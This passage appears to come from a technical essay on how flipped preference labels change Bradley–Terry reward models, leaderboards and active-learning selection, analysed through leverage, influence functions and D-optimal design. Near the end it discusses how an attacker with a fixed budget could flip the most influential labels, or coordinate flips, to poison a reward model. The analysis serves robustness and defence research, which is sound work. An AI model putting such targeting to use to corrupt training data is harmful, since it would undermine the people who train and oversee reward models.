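The right-hand side increases with h, so ranking pairs by information gain is the same as ranking them by leverage. Leverage is how much flipping a pair's label changes that pair's own win probability. When s is small, the BALD score gives nearly the same order.

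The selector's preference for a pair is probably related to how much a flipped label on that pair changes the estimate. A label can be informative only if the fit responds to it, and the fitting procedure can't distinguish correct labels from wrong ones. A wrong label therefore does a lot of damage on a pair where a correct one would be very informative.

The match does not hold for entropy. The table below again uses the toy reward model, which has 100 comparisons on formality, 4 on correctness and none on humour. It shows the flip effects alongside the earlier scores for pairs that differ by one unit of a single feature.

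| Pair differs in | Entropy (bits) | D-optimal gain | Flip effect on own margin | Flip effect on own win probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | 1.00 | 0.112 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Correctness | 0.84 | 0.052 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Formality | 1.00 | 0.005 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

The humour and formality pairs have the same entropy, but a flipped label changes the win probability of the humour pair about 21 times as much. This is because the flipped label is the only evidence about humour, while a hundred earlier labels on formality limit its effect there. The correctness pair has the lowest entropy of the three, yet a flip still changes its win probability about ten times as much as a flip on the formality pair does.

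Among pairs with equal s, entropy does predict how much a flip changes a pair's win probability, because h rises with v when s is fixed. So in a pool where coverage varies little, which is uncommon for language-model responses, the entropy selector's top pairs will be the ones whose win probabilities a flip changes most.

Statisticians know that leverage can miss outliers when the predicted probability is very high or very low. *Diagnostics for Logistic Regression*, a university course text, notes that leverage drops off sharply at these extremes. SAS's *The LOGISTIC Procedure*, a software manual, gives the range as probabilities below about 0.1 or above about 0.9, which for a comparison means a margin of more than about 2.2 in either direction. The course text recommends leaving out the factor v and looking at the remaining factor, which in the notation used here is zᵀH₊⁻¹z, the flip effect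 on the margin.

### The same coverage, different margins

The table compares two equally well covered pairs (s = 1), a tie and a pair with a margin of 3, to show the effect of the margin alone. It also includes a tie with s = 4. The table's exact columns come from solving the fit twice, once with each label, using a normal distribution of variance s in place of all the other labels.

| Pair | Information gain | Margin effect, formula | Margin effect, exact | Probability effect, formula | Probability effect, exact |
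|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tie, s = 1 | 0.112 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Margin 3, s = 1 | 0.022 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Tie, s = 4 | 0.347 | 2.00 | 2.09 | 0.50 | 0.48 |

In the exact refit with s = 1, the tied pair's fitted margin is 0.40 if the first response wins and −0.40 if it loses, which gives win probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40. The lopsided pair's margin is 3.05 if the favourite wins and 2.11 if it loses, which gives the favourite win probabilities of 0.95 and 0.89. Flipping the label therefore moves the lopsided pair's margin about 17 per cent more than the tied pair's, but changes its win probability less than a third as much.

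Two developers could flip the same two labels, inspect the same two refitted models and disagree about which flip did more harm without either being wrong, if one compares reward margins and the other compares predicted choices. Margins of 2.11 and 3.05 differ by almost a full unit of reward, but the difference barely matters to someone who only wants to know which response people will choose.

The lopsided pair's lead on the margin scale is small here, and it shrinks as coverage improves. Since v is never more than 0.25, the margin effect always lies between s/(1 + s/4) and s. At s = 0.1 those limits are less than 3 per cent apart, so in a well-covered direction the size of the margin effect has almost nothing to do with how close the comparison is. It depends on coverage. (A flip on a lopsided comparison can do far more than a flip on a tie when the feature differences are unequal too.)

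A flip changes both the margin and the win probability more when the other data cover the pair poorly. The tie with s = 4 might be a pair whose feature direction has received a quarter as much information as that of the tie with s = 1. A flip moves its margin by 2 instead of 0.8 and its win probability by 0.5 instead of 0.2. Both changes are also larger than those for the lopsided pair. Because the label itself supplies some information, a flip on a tie can move its margin by at most 1/v = 4 under the formula, however little information the other data provide about the pair.

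Selectors such as ActiveDPO rank pairs by s alone. When v·s is small, a flip moves a pair's own margin by close to s, so these selectors rank pairs almost exactly by the size of that effect. Information gain ranks pairs by the flip's effect on the other scale.

### Effects on other pairs

The analysis so far covers how a pair's label affects the estimate for that same pair. Developers rarely need that estimate again. They use the reward model to score new responses, so they care about how a flipped label changes those scores.

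Let u be the feature difference of some other pair. A flip on the pair with difference z moves the other pair's margin by

uᵀH₊⁻¹z

and its win probability by that amount times the other pair's own v. Neither information gain nor leverage determines this number, because neither depends on u.

In the toy model, the features do not interact. A flip on the humour pair changes the weight on humour by 0.80, which shifts only the comparisons between responses that differ in humour. If users of the eventual language model mostly ask factual questions, almost none of the comparisons that matter will shift. The correctness pair has less than half the information gain, and a flip on it changes the weight on correctness by 0.50, but this shifts nearly all of the comparisons that matter. In a real reward model the features are correlated, so a flipped label on a pair of jokes would probably also change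 the scores of some factual answers.

The own-margin effect does set a limit. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a flip cannot move another pair's margin by more than

√(zᵀH₊⁻¹z · uᵀH₊⁻¹u)

The first factor is how much the flip changes the labelled pair's own margin, and the second is how uncertain the other pair's margin remains. A flip that barely changes its own pair's margin can greatly change another pair's margin only if that margin is still very uncertain.

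Researchers interested in particular predictions compute a flipped label's effect on those predictions directly. *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* (2023) estimates how relabelling each training point would change the predicted probability at one test point, then ranks the training points by effect and starts from the largest to find a small set of labels that would reverse the prediction. The ranking is different for every test point.

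The effect of dropping votes from a ranking of language models can depend heavily on which votes are dropped. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between the answers of two language models. They used influence functions to find the votes with the largest effect on the gap between two models' scores, dropped those votes and refitted the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Dropping two of about 57,000 votes (0.003 per cent) changed the top-ranked model. When they instead dropped 1 per cent of the votes at random, the original top model stayed first in 77 of 100 trials.

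They removed votes rather than reversing them. But a flip pulls with strength 1, while a removal pulls with strength |y − p|, which is always less than 1, so reversing those two votes would push the scores further in the same direction.

The table sets out the answer for each scale.

| Quantity that changes | Size of the flip effect | Do the selector's top pairs have the largest effects? |
|---|---|---|
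| The pair's own win probability | v·s/(1 + v·s) | Information gain: yes. Entropy: only among pairs with equal s |
| The pair's own margin | s/(1 + v·s) | Not in general. With equal s, the order reverses for both selectors. Poorly covered pairs have large effects |
| Another pair's margin | uᵀH₊⁻¹z | No general rule. It depends on the features the pairs share |
| Another pair's win probability | The effect on its margin times its own v | No general rule. The effect is largest if the *other* pair is a near tie |

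### The accuracy of the formulas

Influence functions have a reputation for underestimating how much a model changes when examples are removed. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, fitted logistic regressions to fixed features of images, emails and sound recordings, removed between 0.1 and 5 per cent of the examples, and compared the predicted changes with those from refitting. Plain influence functions typically predicted too small a change, especially when there were few examples for the number of features (one dataset had 1,800 images and 2,048 features). Strong regularisation eliminated the problem.

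The influence function underestimates the change because removing an example also removes its contribution to the information matrix, so the remaining data constrain the weights less. A Newton step accounts for this by approximating the new objective with a quadratic at the current weights and moving to that quadratic's optimum. For a single observation in logistic regression, this means dividing the influence-function estimate by 1 − h, where h is the observation's leverage. Daryl Pregibon noticed in 1981 that the corrected estimate is accurate.

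With a win recorded, the tie with s = 4 has a fitted margin of 1.04. Removing the label brings the margin back to 0, but the influence function predicts a change of only 0.59. The leverage at the fitted weights is 0.44, and dividing 0.59 by 1 − 0.44 = 0.56 gives the correct change of 1.04, up to rounding.

A flip does not need this correction. The outcome variance v depends on the margin but not on the label, so flipping the label leaves the information matrix unchanged at any given weights. The influence function and the Newton step therefore both give H₊⁻¹z. The best-known failure of influence functions, which occurs with removals, does not carry over to flips as long as H₊ includes the flipped pair.

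A different error remains because the outcome variances, and with them the information matrix, change as the weights move. According to Breheny's lecture notes on regression, one-step approximations are usually good but can be quite wrong for a point with very large influence. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) supports the first part of this for logistic regression with n examples and d normally distributed features. When one random example is removed, the error of the influence function is d^(3/2)/n² and that of the Newton step is d/n², ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, so both shrink quickly as n grows. The theorem requires d to be far below √n, which for 4,096 features means far more than 17 million labels, though Rubinstein and Hopkins do not expect the behaviour to change abruptly outside that range.

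Active learning often starts with few labels and large s, where the formulas can be misleading. For a pair with a margin of 3 and s = 9, they put the flip effect at 6.4 on the margin and 0.29 on the win probability, but exact refits give 3.8 and 0.58. The estimates differ because the formulas use only the slope at the starting margin, where the win probability curve is nearly flat. An upset moves the fitted margin from 3 to about −0.5, through the region near zero where the win probability changes fastest and each label is most informative.

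At this level of uncertainty, D-optimal gain does not even rank the pairs correctly by the effect of a flip. The gain of that lopsided pair is 0.17, half the 0.35 of the tie with s = 4, but in exact refits a flip changes the lopsided pair's win probability by 0.58 and the tie's by only 0.48. The identity between information gain and leverage is exact, but leverage is only a local estimate of a flip's effect, and it is accurate only when a single label cannot move the margin far. In these examples the estimate works well at s = 1 and poorly at s = 9 for the lopsided pair. An active learner could avoid the problem by collecting some random labels first.

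### Neural reward models

If developers freeze a language model and train only a linear reward on its last-layer features, the reward model is a logistic regression and everything above applies. Kusaka and colleagues analyse both this setup and the more common one, in which training also changes the features. Shen and colleagues retrain the whole network after each selection, so a flip that appears harmless under their information matrix could still do harm by changing the features.

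Yang and colleagues extend their theorem to show that, for any differentiable reward model, a flip shifts the gradient of the loss by the difference between the gradients of the two responses' rewards. The win probability still cancels out, but this difference replaces z and changes as the network trains, so the shift is no longer constant. They also point out that a small gradient at some set of weights does not guarantee that a network's training will end near those weights. The identity covers only the reward model, and the flip affects what the language model writes only through the reinforcement learning that follows.

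The matrix H₊ is harder to handle. Influence functions assume that training has reached an optimum and that the loss curves upwards in every direction around it, but large networks usually satisfy neither condition. Rubinstein and Hopkins write in their accuracy paper that significant questions remain about influence functions in neural networks, and their paper on rescaling cites studies in which the estimates were too small. The matrix can also be too large to invert directly. For a reward model with 42 million trainable weights, the information matrix has nearly two quadrillion entries.

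Researchers approximate the inverse instead. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) uses the conjugate gradient method, which solves for H⁻¹ times a vector step by step without forming the inverse. Filtering noisy comparisons out of a preference dataset with this method produced better reward models. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) uses influence functions to estimate how leaving a preference pair out of DPO training would change performance on a validation set.

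Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) report the most detailed test on a reward model in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B as a reward model on 15,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. In one experiment they flipped 6.56 per cent of the labels to favour the longer response, and in another 4.17 per cent to favour the more sycophantic one. They then estimated how much each training comparison raised the loss on a small, carefully chosen validation set, for instance one in which the preferred responses were both helpful and short. They suspected comparisons with high estimates of having flipped labels. To make the calculation practical, they compressed each gradient from 42 million numbers to about 65,000.

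The scores identified the flipped labels better than GPT-4o and several outlier-detection methods did. Min and colleagues also ran the method on the original labels and showed 100 of the flagged comparisons to human annotators, who judged 47 to be mislabelled. A random sample might also have contained many errors, since the paper on dataset pruning cites an estimate that 20 to 40 per cent of preference data is noisy.

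This is good evidence that influence estimates can rank labels usefully in a large reward model, but weaker evidence about the effect of flipping a label. Min and colleagues measured the effect of giving a comparison more weight rather than flipping its label, and that effect depends on how surprising the label is. Detecting flipped labels also requires only a roughly correct ranking, so a method could find most of them and still be wrong by a factor of five about how much each one changed the reward model.

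Their approximation of the inverse, DataInf, is also a poor fit for measuring coverage. It computes a separate inverse for each comparison and averages the results, whereas the correct procedure is to add up the information first and then invert. Averaging understates the information from rare kinds of comparison. In the toy model, the 4 correctness comparisons among 104 reduce the margin uncertainty of a correctness pair from 1 to 0.56. With the same regularisation, DataInf gives about 0.96, close to the value with no correctness labels. Since flip effects depend so heavily on s, such estimates could be badly wrong about which flips matter in sparsely covered directions.

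For a linear reward on frozen features, developers can check the estimates. Huang and colleagues' procedure for chatbot rankings would also work here. It uses influence functions to find suspicious labels, then refits exactly with those labels changed. On a dataset of about 50,000 votes, the whole check took under three minutes on a laptop, although a ranking has far fewer weights than a reward model. For a fully trained network, each exact check requires a training run, and random variation between two runs on the same data may be larger than the effect of a single flipped label.

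## When does a flip on a lopsided comparison matter more?

If the other labels on the same kind of difference are also lopsided, a flip on a lopsided comparison can move the reward margin many times further than a flip on a near tie. That shift can change how the reward model ranks a third response. Reversing the order of the lopsided pair itself usually takes far more flips.

### One pair, a hundred judgements

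Suppose 100 people judge the same two responses, and the reward model has no other data about them. Without regularisation, the fitted win probability equals the first response's share of the votes, and the margin is the logarithm of the ratio of the two vote counts. The table shows what happens when one vote switches from the first response to the second.

| Votes before | Votes after | Margin before | Margin after | Change in margin |
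|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 49–51 | 0 | −0.04 | 0.04 |
| 75–25 | 74–26 | 1.10 | 1.05 | 0.05 |
| 90–10 | 89–11 | 2.20 | 2.09 | 0.11 |
| 95–5 | 94–6 | 2.94 | 2.75 | 0.19 |
| 99–1 | 98–2 | 4.60 | 3.89 | 0.70 |

The win rate falls by 0.01 in every row, but the margin moves more than 17 times as far in the last row as in the first. A second dissenting vote at 99–1 cuts the odds from 99 to 49, while the same change at 50–50 cuts them only from 1 to 0.96.

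The information matrix gives the reason. A flip pulls on the fit equally hard in every row, so how far the margin moves depends on how much the other labels resist. Each label contributes its outcome variance v to that resistance. A hundred labels contribute 25 in the first row and only 0.99 in the last, and the predicted changes are the reciprocals, 0.04 and 1.01. (The second figure is too high because the information doubles to 1.96 on the way from 99–1 to 98–2.) If the two responses have a and b votes, the predicted change can also be written as

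1/a + 1/b

so the smaller count largely determines it. The size of a strong preference depends on a handful of upsets, however many votes there are on the other side. Reversing the only upset at 99–1 would even leave the fit with no finite margin.

This result differs from the earlier finding that a flip moved a lopsided pair's margin only 17 per cent further than a tie's, because the earlier calculation gave both pairs the same margin uncertainty s. Here both pairs have the same number of labels, and because lopsided labels carry little information, s is about 25 times as large for the 99–1 pair. A developer who counts labels would call the two pairs equally well covered, although the information matrix shows that the 99–1 pair is less well covered.

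Neither entropy nor D-optimal selection favors the pair whose margin a flip moves more. Entropy selection scores the 50–50 pair at 1 bit and the 99–1 pair at 0.08 bits, so it ranks the pair whose margin moves less first. D-optimal selection scores the two pairs equally, because v·s for one more label is 1/100 for both. The 99–1 pair's smaller v exactly offsets its larger s.

Regularisation shrinks the difference between a flip's effect on a lopsided comparison and its effect on an even one. With λ = 1 and a feature difference of one unit, as in the toy model, the penalty limits the 99–1 margin to 3.14, and a flip lowers it to 2.95. That change of 0.19 is still about five times the change at 50–50.

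Adding labels on less lopsided comparisons also reduces the effect of a flip. Suppose the two responses differ along a single feature direction, and developers add 100 comparisons between responses that differ half as much along that direction. The favourite wins about 91 per cent of those, which is close to the most informative win rate. The added comparisons raise the information about the original margin from 0.99 to about 3.1, which cuts the predicted effect of a flip by two-thirds.

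Random labelling errors also bias lopsided pairs more than even ones. Errors in the two directions tend to cancel at 50–50, but at 99–1 nearly every error turns a win for the favourite into an upset, so the errors add up. If 5 per cent of labels are reversed at random, a true win rate of 0.99 becomes an observed rate of 0.94, and the margin falls from 4.6 to about 2.8 however many labels developers collect. The margin shrinks less if people make fewer mistakes on easy comparisons, as seems likely.

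### Strong preferences and a third response

The drop from 4.60 to 3.89 leaves the favourite clear, but it matters when the reward model compares the favourite with something else.

Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, ask how much a small change in one learned probability alters the prediction for a pair that nobody has compared. Take three responses, A, B and C. The data compare A with C and B with C, and the model has to work out A against B. Under the Bradley–Terry model the margins add:

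margin of A over B = margin of A over C + margin of C over B

In Xu and Kankanhalli's example, C beats B with probability 0.02, a margin of −3.89. If A beats C with probability 0.9999, a margin of 9.21, the margins sum to 5.32 and A beats B with probability 0.995. (Xu and Kankanhalli print 0.96 for this result in one place and 0.95 in another, but their formula gives 0.995.) If A beats C with probability 0.9801, a margin of 3.90, the sum is almost zero and A and B are tied. Two reward models that differ by two percentage points on A against C therefore differ by about fifty points on A against B, because they compare A and B by how rarely each loses to C.

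The rate at which one probability changes with the other is the ratio of their outcome variances:

v of A against B ÷ v of A against C

The ratio is about 22 at probabilities of 0.99 and 0.02, the centre of their example. It is large only if the comparison in the data is lopsided and the implied one is not. A strong preference alone does not make the model fragile, since the ratio would be 1 if B and C were evenly matched. Under a formula that Xu and Kankanhalli derive, the ratio exceeds 2 in about 7 per cent of the space of possible probabilities and exceeds 10 in about 0.3 per cent.

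Real rewards are not spread evenly over that space. On 8,552 test pairs from Anthropic's preference data, a reward model with 70 billion parameters gave the preferred response a probability of at least 0.99 in 21 per cent of cases. An older, smaller reward model did so in only 2 per cent. How often the problem arises therefore depends heavily on the reward model.

Xu and Kankanhalli also found an example in the larger model. A user asked for a poison that would make someone ill, and the model compared two refusals with a detailed harmful answer. The shorter refusal won with probability 0.9993 and a slightly longer one with probability 0.9820. Against a briefer and less harmful answer, the shorter refusal won with probability 0.95, but the longer one's probability was only 0.44. The two refusals differed by more than three units of reward, even though their probabilities of beating the detailed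 answer differed by less than 0.02.

Xu and Kankanhalli then tested whether this sensitivity appears in trained language models. They used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on invented preferences among dogs, cats and birds. The first animal beat the second in 99 per cent of their comparisons, the second beat the third at a rate that varied between datasets, and no example compared the first with the third. Small changes in that rate sometimes took the model from almost never choosing the first animal over the third to almost always doing so. When the first animal beat the second only half the time, the model's choice changed more gradually. Some of the jumps fell outside the sensitive region, which Xu and Kankanhalli tentatively attribute to the language model's existing biases and to difficulties in optimisation.

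None of these experiments flipped a single label. An observed win rate of 0.9999 needs at least 10,000 judgements, and lowering it to 0.9801 would take 198 flips. With fewer judgements, one flip can have a large effect. If A beats C by 99 votes to 1 and B beats C by 98 to 2, with no votes between A and B, the implied probability that A beats B is 0.67. Flipping one of A's wins makes its record 98–2 as well, and the implied probability drops to 0.50. So a single flip on a lopsided comparison can change a win probability by 0.17, but only for a different pair that is closely matched.

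The example depends on having no direct comparison between A and B. Suppose ten people also judge A against B and favour A by 7 to 3, roughly as the other votes predict. Those ten labels carry about three times as much information about the margin between A and B as the 200 lopsided ones. By the first-order formula, they cut the effect of a flip between A and C on that margin from about 1.0 to about 0.25. A flip on one of the ten direct labels would move it by about 0.36, so the closer comparison has the larger effect again. Xu and Kankanhalli suggest having people rank three or more responses at a time, which their theory predicts would be less sensitive and which would also supply the direct comparison.

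### Two votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, has the same structure. In the study described earlier, Huang and colleagues changed its top-ranked model by dropping two of 57,477 votes. The models that swapped places were two versions of GPT-4 with almost equal scores. In each dropped vote, one of these models had lost to a far weaker one, once to Vicuna-13b and once to Stripedhyena-nous-7b.

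The first voter asked how to make Python classes that others could install, and preferred an answer from Vicuna-13b that broke off before the end. The second, a student who wanted ideas for C++ projects, preferred a list of general AI applications to one about C++. Huang and colleagues showed both pairs to GPT-5.1, which judged the GPT-4 answer clearly better each time. The Decoder quotes Tamara Broderick, one of the researchers, as saying that the voters may have misclicked or not paid attention. If they misclicked, the right correction would be to flip the labels rather than remove them.

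The paper names GPT-4-0125-preview as the original leader in some places and GPT-4-1106-preview in others, and it ranks Vicuna-13b both 43rd and 22nd. The main finding holds despite these inconsistencies. Dropping a model's defeats can only raise it relative to its rivals, so the model that lost both votes must have been second.

Two votes were enough to change the leader because the gap at the top was small. After Huang and colleagues removed every match involving the second-placed model, they had to drop 38 votes to change the leader. After they removed the second- to fifth-placed models, they had to drop 63, still only about 0.1 per cent of the data. Dropping votes at random had much less effect. The leader kept its place in 97 of 100 trials when they dropped a random 0.1 per cent of the votes, or about 57, and in 77 of 100 when they dropped a random 1 per cent.

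The models that change places are therefore nearly tied, but the votes that reorder them need not come from close matchups. At other positions on the leaderboard, the decisive votes came from both close and lopsided matchups. Huang and colleagues pushed the fifth-placed model out of the top five by dropping three of its wins over a GPT-4 model at the top of the table. They swapped the tenth and eleventh models by dropping one vote between them. Every vote they dropped, at any position, involved at least one of the models that changed places.

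These results concern removals, which favour upsets because removing a surprising label shifts the scores more. A rough calculation shows that the most influential flips need not be the same votes. Let A be the second-placed model and B the leader, with independent errors in their scores. A vote between A and B affects both scores, so its effect on the gap is proportional to the sum of their variances. A vote between A and a weak model affects the gap only through A's score. Suppose B's score has variance 1 and A's has variance 2 because A has played fewer matches.

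| Vote | Effect of removal on the gap | Effect of a flip on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| A loses to B, an even match | 1.5 | 3 |
| A loses to a weak model, a 5 per cent upset | 1.9 | 2 |

Removing a comparison has the largest effect when the comparison is an upset, whereas flipping one has the largest effect when it is a near tie. Chatbot Arena is therefore good evidence that lopsided comparisons can matter a great deal, but not that flipping them matters more than flipping close ones.

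Huang and colleagues' printed formula for the influence of a vote contains an extra factor p(1 − p), which could mislead anyone who extends their work. This factor would make removing an upset that had a 5 per cent chance seem about a third as influential as removing a vote from an even match. Under the standard formula, removing the upset is nearly twice as influential, other things equal. The reported ranking changes do not depend on the formula, because the researchers refitted the scores exactly after dropping the votes.

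In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, a later study of the same data, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) flip votes as well as remove them. Using the standard formula, they find that three flips or five removals change the leader. Both counts are upper limits on the minimum needed, since Huang and colleagues had already changed the leader with two removals. The gap between the two searches is much larger for a leaderboard of web-development models, where Oyarhoseini and colleagues needed 179 removals and Huang and colleagues needed 18.

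Oyarhoseini and colleagues also report that the largest effects of flips often came from votes between closely matched models and from votes that connected models with varied opponents. They found no consistent relation between how surprising a vote's outcome was and its influence. This agrees with the rough calculation and suggests that flips matter more on near ties, but the evidence is not strong. The researchers correlated signed effects, which mix the direction of a change with its size. They also define closeness as the logarithm of the skill gap, which as written would give high values to models that are far apart.

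### Reversing the order of a pair

Near ties are arguably the more influential comparisons if damage means a change in which response the model prefers. With 100 judgements, one flip turns a 51–49 lead into a tie and a second reverses it, while a 95–5 lead needs 45 flips to become a tie and 46 to reverse. With 101 judgements, a single flip reverses a 51–50 lead.

The first flip on a lopsided pair gives a poor estimate of how many flips would bring the margin to zero. At 95–5, the first flip lowers the margin of 2.94 by 0.19, and at that rate about 15 flips would be enough. It actually takes 45, because as the votes even out, each one carries more information and the next flip moves the margin less, by only 0.04 near 50–50. At 99–1, the same method gives an estimate of about seven flips, but it takes 49.

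Erasing the favourite's lead takes twice as many removals as flips, because removing one of its votes cuts the lead by one and flipping one cuts it by two. A 95–5 split becomes a tie after 45 flips or 90 removals. Oyarhoseini and colleagues sometimes found the same ratio on leaderboards. On MT-Bench, 46 flips or 92 removals out of 3,355 judgements changed the leader. On a leaderboard of models that answer questions about images, it took 25 flips or 50 removals.

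These counts assume many judgements of the same pair, but in reward modelling a pair often has just one. Other labels that agree, whether on the same pair or similar ones, protect a lopsided pair against reversal. A sparsely covered pair may have no such labels, in which case one flip turns 1–0 into 0–1 and reverses the model's preference, even if 95 per cent of people would have agreed with the original label.

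Counting reversals also treats them all as equally bad. That may be fair on a leaderboard, since first place brings attention that second place does not. But when a reward model chooses between two responses, the harm from a reversal depends on how many people would have preferred the response it rejected. Reversing a 51–49 preference means two fewer people in every hundred get the response they prefer, while reversing a 95–5 preference means ninety fewer do.

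## Does selection concentrate influence or spread it?

Information-gain selection spreads influence. It picks pairs whose labels would have high leverage, but each new label lowers the leverage of similar labels. In a finished D-optimal dataset, flipping any pair's label changes that pair's predicted win probability by about the same amount. Entropy selection doesn't even out leverage in this way, and can leave important parts of the reward model dependent on a few labels. Under either rule, the number of features caps the total leverage, so each label has a larger share when fewer are collected.

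### The sum of the leverages

If H is the information matrix of the whole dataset, a label's leverage, the response of its pair's fitted win probability to that label, is v·zᵀH⁻¹z. To add these up, note that zᵀH⁻¹z equals the trace of H⁻¹·z·zᵀ, where the trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries. Therefore

sum of leverages = trace(H⁻¹ · sum of v·z·zᵀ)

Without regularisation, the sum on the right is H itself, so the product is the identity matrix, whose trace is the number of features, d.

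*Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a textbook, shows that in ordinary linear regression with n observations, the mean leverage is d/n, so the largest leverage is at least d/n. The result also holds for logistic regression, because the linear formulas apply once each row of the data is multiplied by √v. *Influence Sketching* (2016) explains this substitution, which is due to Pregibon.

With 50 features, the mean leverage is 0.01 for 5,000 labels and 0.10 for 500. Flipping a typical label therefore moves that pair's win probability by about one percentage point in the larger dataset and ten points in the smaller one. An active learner that uses a tenth as many labels makes each label ten times as influential on average, whichever pairs it picks.

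Regularisation lowers the total. Let μ₁ to μ_d be the eigenvalues of the sum of v·z·zᵀ, which measure how much information the labels supply along each of d independent directions. The leverages then sum to

μ₁/(μ₁ + λ) + … + μ_d/(μ_d + λ)

which statisticians call the effective dimension or the effective number of parameters. A direction counts for almost 1 if the labels supply much more information about it than the penalty does, and for almost nothing if they supply much less. *Designing for Prediction* (2026) proves this for penalised linear regression with any arrangement of the data. Its total includes an extra 1 for the constant term, which the Bradley–Terry model lacks.

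In the toy reward model, the labels supply 25 units of information about formality, 0.79 about correctness and none about humour, and λ is 1. The effective dimension is 0.96 + 0.44 + 0 = 1.40. A hundred formality labels share the 0.96, so each has a leverage of about 0.01, while four correctness labels share the 0.44, or 0.11 each. The mean leverage is 0.013, but a correctness label has about eleven times the leverage of a formality label.

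Real reward models have many more features. Liu and colleagues list feature vectors that range from 768 numbers for the smallest GPT-2 to 12,288 for GPT-3. When features outnumber labels, an unregularised fit can usually reproduce every label, including the wrong ones, so only regularisation keeps the leverages low.

The cap does not require a linear model. *Bayesian Measures of Leverage and Influence* (Plummer, 2025) defines leverage for any Bayesian model as how far apart, on average, two randomly drawn sets of plausible weights are in their predictions for an observation. These leverages also sum to an effective number of parameters. For a comparison with small s, leverage is approximately v·s, the quantity that information gain depends on. In a neural reward model, the hard part is drawing the plausible weights, which developers can do only roughly.

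### A fixed number or a fixed fraction of flips

Whether flipped labels do more harm in a small dataset than in a large one depends on how many there are. The table compares ten flips with an error rate of 2 per cent, for 50 features and no regularisation. In both cases the wrong labels are chosen at random.

| | 5,000 labels | 500 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Mean leverage | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Expected summed leverage of 10 flips | 0.1 | 1.0 |
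| Number of flips at 2 per cent | 100 | 10 |
| Expected summed leverage at 2 per cent | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Ten flips have ten times the summed leverage in the smaller dataset. At a fixed error rate, the smaller dataset has a tenth as many flips and each has ten times the leverage, so the total stays the same. If a randomly chosen fraction ε of the labels is wrong, the expected total is

ε·n × d/n = ε·d

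A fixed rate is the natural assumption for careless labellers, and a fixed number for an attacker with a limited budget.

The same total leverage changes each prediction more in a smaller dataset. When all the pairs are near ties, the squared changes that one flip makes to the win probabilities of all the labelled pairs add up to the flipped pair's leverage. Random flips on near ties change the predictions in unrelated directions, so their squared changes roughly add. A total of 1.0 means a typical change of 0.014 in each win probability when spread over 5,000 pairs, and 0.045 when spread over 500. Ordinary sampling error is larger in the smaller dataset by the same factor, so the flips move a typical prediction by about 28 per cent of its standard error in both datasets.

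Random flips on exact ties can move the fit, but they leave the reward model as accurate, on average, as it was before. An honest label on an exact tie is equally likely to favour either response, and a random flip doesn't change those odds. On lopsided pairs, however, random flips bias the margin towards zero.

The formula ε·d also assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong. In the toy model, an attacker could instead flip the four correctness labels, which have a total leverage of 0.44, about eight times the expected total for four random flips. The attacker's advantage over random errors depends on how unevenly leverage is distributed across the dataset.

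### Designs that level the leverages

Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that a design which fully achieves D-optimality also levels the leverages.

To state their result, describe a design by the share of the labels that it gives to each pair in the pool, and let M be the average information per label, so that H = n·M without regularisation. The Kiefer–Wolfowitz equivalence theorem, which *The Statistical Compass* (2026) presents for linear models, establishes that the following conditions pick out the same designs:

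- The determinant of M is as large as possible.
- The largest value of v·zᵀM⁻¹z over all pairs in the pool is as small as possible.
- That largest value is exactly d.

In a linear model v is constant, but in a logistic model it depends on the unknown weights, so the theorem holds only locally, for a design computed at assumed weights. *Optimal Designs for Copula Models* (2014) gives a local version for nonlinear models, in which a design is D-optimal at the assumed weights if and only if no candidate's value exceeds the number of parameters. *Optimal designs for discrete choice models via graph Laplacians* (2022) applies the theorem to choices among small sets of options and adds that every set an optimal design uses reaches this limit.

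The sum of the leverages explains why. Shifting a small share of the labels to a pair z changes the logarithm of the determinant at the rate

v·zᵀM⁻¹z − d

No shift can improve a D-optimal design, so no pair in the pool has a value above d. The leverages of the pairs in the design sum to d, so their values average exactly d. Since none is above d, all of them must equal d. Dividing by n gives every label the same leverage, d/n. The largest leverage in any dataset is at least d/n, so no other design can have a smaller maximum.

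Suppose that the two responses in each comparison differ by one unit in just one of 50 features, and a developer can afford 500 labels. The D-optimal design gives every feature ten labels, however rare the feature is in the pool and however lopsided its comparisons are. One flip can change a 5–5 split on a feature to 4–6, or a 9–1 split to 8–2. Either flip moves the estimated win probability by 0.10, which equals d/n (50/500).

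Random sampling gives no such protection. If a feature appears in one in every 500 pairs, a random sample of 500 has a 37 per cent chance of missing it and a 37 per cent chance of including it exactly once. If it appears once, a single label determines whether the feature raises or lowers the reward model's score. With weak regularisation (λ = 0.01), the first response's fitted win probability is 0.966 if it is labelled as preferred and 0.034 if the second is, so flipping the label changes the probability by 0.93.

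A D-optimal design levels the effect of a flip on win probabilities, but not on reward margins. Flipping one label moves the margin by 0.41 when it changes a 5–5 split to 4–6, and by 0.81 when it changes 9–1 to 8–2. A flip in a D-optimal dataset moves the pair's own margin by about d/(n·v), which is larger for lopsided pairs. *An Experimental Design Approach for Regret Minimization in Logistic Bandits* (2022) points out that in a logistic model, even a design that minimises the largest margin uncertainty may leave that uncertainty large. To level the effect on margins in the example, a developer would have to give the 9–1 feature almost three times as many labels as the 5–5 feature.

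Equalizing leverage across labels does not stop an attacker from coordinating flips. Flipping four of the majority labels on one feature turns an 8–2 split into 4–6 and reverses the fitted preference, whereas four random flips would usually land on four different features. Summed leverage does not capture this difference, because it is now the same for every set of four labels.

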